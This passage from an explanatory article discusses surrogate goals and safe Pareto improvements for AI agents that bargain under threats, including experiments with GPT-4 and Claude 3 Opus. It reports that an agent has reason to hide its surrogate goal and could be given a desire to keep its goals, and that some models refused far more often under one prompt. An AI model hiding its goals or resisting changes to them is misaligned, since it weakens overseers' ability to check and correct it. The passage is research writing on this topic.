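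### Would agents with expectations agree to this?

Principals often have expectations about how the other side will bargain. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) study principals who choose the program with the highest expected payoff, given their beliefs about the other side's program. Each program can read the other's code.

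In one example, two AI assistants try to arrange a meeting for their principals. The first slot gives the principals payoffs of 3 and 1, the second gives them 1 and 3, and the third gives them 1 each. If the assistants don't agree, both principals get 0. Both assistants may insist on their own principal's favourite slot because each principal expects the other side to give way, and then no meeting takes place.

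DiGiovanni and colleagues add a second stage. The programs first work out what they would do by default. If that would be inefficient, they switch to a better outcome that both accept, such as the third slot. If they don't accept the same outcome, they follow their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each principal does at least as well with some program of this kind, provided the principal is certain that others won't punish a willingness to renegotiate.

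Each program can also name a set of acceptable outcomes, which can depend on what the other program accepts. Under similar assumptions, each principal can then secure at least the lowest payoff they would get in any efficient outcome, which is 1 in this example. They can't be sure of more, because a principal who also offers outcomes that are better for the other side gives that side a reason to reject the principal's favourite.

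The proof takes each principal's beliefs about the other side as given. But if everyone knows that a clash leads to the third slot, principals have less reason to write programs that yield. Against an assistant that insists on the first slot, the second principal would get 1 by either insisting or yielding, whereas insisting would otherwise get 0. More meetings might then end up in the third slot, where nobody gets 3. The parliaments avoided this by making their commissions treat a harmless clash as if it were a war. DiGiovanni and colleagues leave one-sided changes like Bob's for future work, so their results don't show that Bob's rival would go along with his change.

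### Why the rival might still choose adverts

The rival has to believe that Bob's agent really minds the burning of money, which brings back the problem of checking an AI's goals. Surrogate goals are harder to check in one respect, because the agent builds up no record of caring about them. An agent that regularly avoids danger gives evidence that it wants to survive, but Baumann points out in *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* that an agent should ideally spend nothing on its surrogate goal when it isn't being threatened. Bob could make the goal more convincing by having the agent waste a little money on preventing fires, but this would reduce his gain.

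Once the agent has a surrogate goal, it also has a reason to hide it, because anyone who finds out can use the goal in a threat. Baumann therefore recommends announcing the change before making it. The agent might even want to delete the goal or protect it with another surrogate goal. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who independently had a similar idea, considered this a fatal flaw. Baumann thinks the agent could also be given a desire to keep its new goals.

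Even a rival who believes in the goal may still threaten adverts if they would cost her less than Bob expects. Suppose she owns a newspaper, so the adverts cost her only $60. By the same calculation as before, she gains 38 on average from threatening adverts and 26 from threatening to burn $100, so she chooses adverts. To change her mind, Bob's agent would have to take a threat to burn less than $60 just as seriously. But then rivals without a newspaper could threaten Bob more cheaply too. *Surrogate goals and private information* (Baumann, 2019) models this problem for threateners who privately know how much each threat would harm them, for example by damaging their reputation.

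The rival could also threaten adverts and money-burning together to put more pressure on the agent. Baumann proposes making the agent's dislike of burning grow with the amount burned. If the agent minds the burning of $200 more than that of $100, the rival can increase the pressure by threatening to burn more money instead of adding adverts.

Rivals may also make more threats if the new ones are easier to carry out. Making a platinum sphere is legal, for example, whereas killing someone is a crime. Bob loses 116 per threat without the surrogate goal and 56 with it, so he is better off unless threats become more than twice as common. If his agent gives in 90% of the time, he loses 92 per threat without the goal and 72 with it, and about 28% more threats would cancel the benefit. A surrogate goal therefore helps least when the agent usually gives in, because few threats fail.

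Bob could choose a surrogate goal that makes threats less attractive. Baumann warns that threateners might then punish Bob for adopting it, and would target something he really cares about. Baumann recommends keeping threats about as attractive as they were before, although this is hard when the resources each kind of threat requires vary between threateners and over time.

### Testing surrogate goals in language models

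Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether a language model can treat a threat to burn money like an ordinary threat. They had GPT-4 draft 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a dishonest company demands that a restaurant owner buy a listing in its business directory. Depending on the version, the company threatens to spread damaging rumours or to burn the same amount of its own money. Each scenario also has a version with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

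For each version, the researchers collected 20 answers from the model about whether the target should give in. At first, some models refused to give in to any threat, while others gave in to pointless threats as often as to serious ones. Both kinds of model already treated threats to burn money like any other threat, so the researchers rewrote the basic instructions to get more varied and sensible answers.

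They then compared four methods:

- **Plain prompt:** the instructions explain surrogate goals and ask the model to adopt one.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training teaches the model to answer burning threats as it would answer the matching ordinary threats.
- **Three steps:** the model first decides whether a text contains a threat to burn money, then rewrites any such threat as an ordinary one, and finally responds to the rewritten text.
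- **Three steps with a tuned translator:** this is the same, except that the researchers train a model specially for the rewriting.

In the three-step methods, each step is a separate conversation, so the model that makes the final decision is shown only an ordinary threat. If it were told that the threat was really to burn money, it might refuse more often because the user would not be harmed, and Bob would be tempted to refuse for the same reason.

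### How closely the models matched

The main measure is the squared difference between how often a model gave in to burning threats after the change and how often it gave in to ordinary threats before, averaged over all scenarios. If the rates for one scenario are 40% and 50%, the squared difference is 0.1 squared, or 0.01. An average of 0.001 corresponds to a difference of about 3 percentage points.

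With only 20 answers, chance alone can produce large differences. If a model gives in half the time, two sets of 20 answers will typically differ by about 16 percentage points. The researchers subtracted the error they expected from chance, so some of their estimates are below zero.

To look for side effects, they also wrote 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody makes a threat. In 266, someone plans to burn it, often as performance art, and in the other 950 it would burn by accident. The model could act to save the money or do something else.

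| Method | Match with intended responses to burning threats | Change in behaviour when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, without step-by-step reasoning | Much worse | More than 10 points |
| Plain prompt, with reasoning | Much worse | Slightly over 5 points |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9 points |
| Three steps | Close second | At most 1 to 5 points, depending on the model |

The three-step method also worked well with the tuned translator. Both fine-tuning and the three-step method left responses to ordinary threats almost unchanged and had little or no effect on scores in tests of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. The plain prompt did not lower GPT-4's scores, but it made Claude 3 Opus much worse on some of these tests, apparently because the model refused to answer more often.

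Fine-tuning's small lead over the three-step method is not very reliable. The researchers fine-tuned only GPT-3.5. With the three-step method, that model often refused to rewrite threats, so only 55 of the 101 scenarios gave valid results. Fine-tuning also worked better with GPT-3.5's own answers than with answers from the stronger GPT-4.

The paper appeared in April 2026, but it used GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which are now several generations behind. Current models may follow a plain prompt more closely. The three-step method should depend less on the model, because ordinary code ensures that the final decision is about the rewritten threat.

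The experiment shows that an agent can behave as if it has a surrogate goal, but it doesn't show that the goal would draw threats away from the agent's principal. The models only responded to written scenarios. They didn't have to convince a threatener, and no rival chose between running adverts and burning money. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest measuring how much other agents can extract with each kind of threat.

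The agents also had only two responses, to give in or not. Bob's agent might want to answer hostile adverts with a positive campaign of its own, but it is unclear what the equivalent response would be if the rival threatened to burn her money instead.
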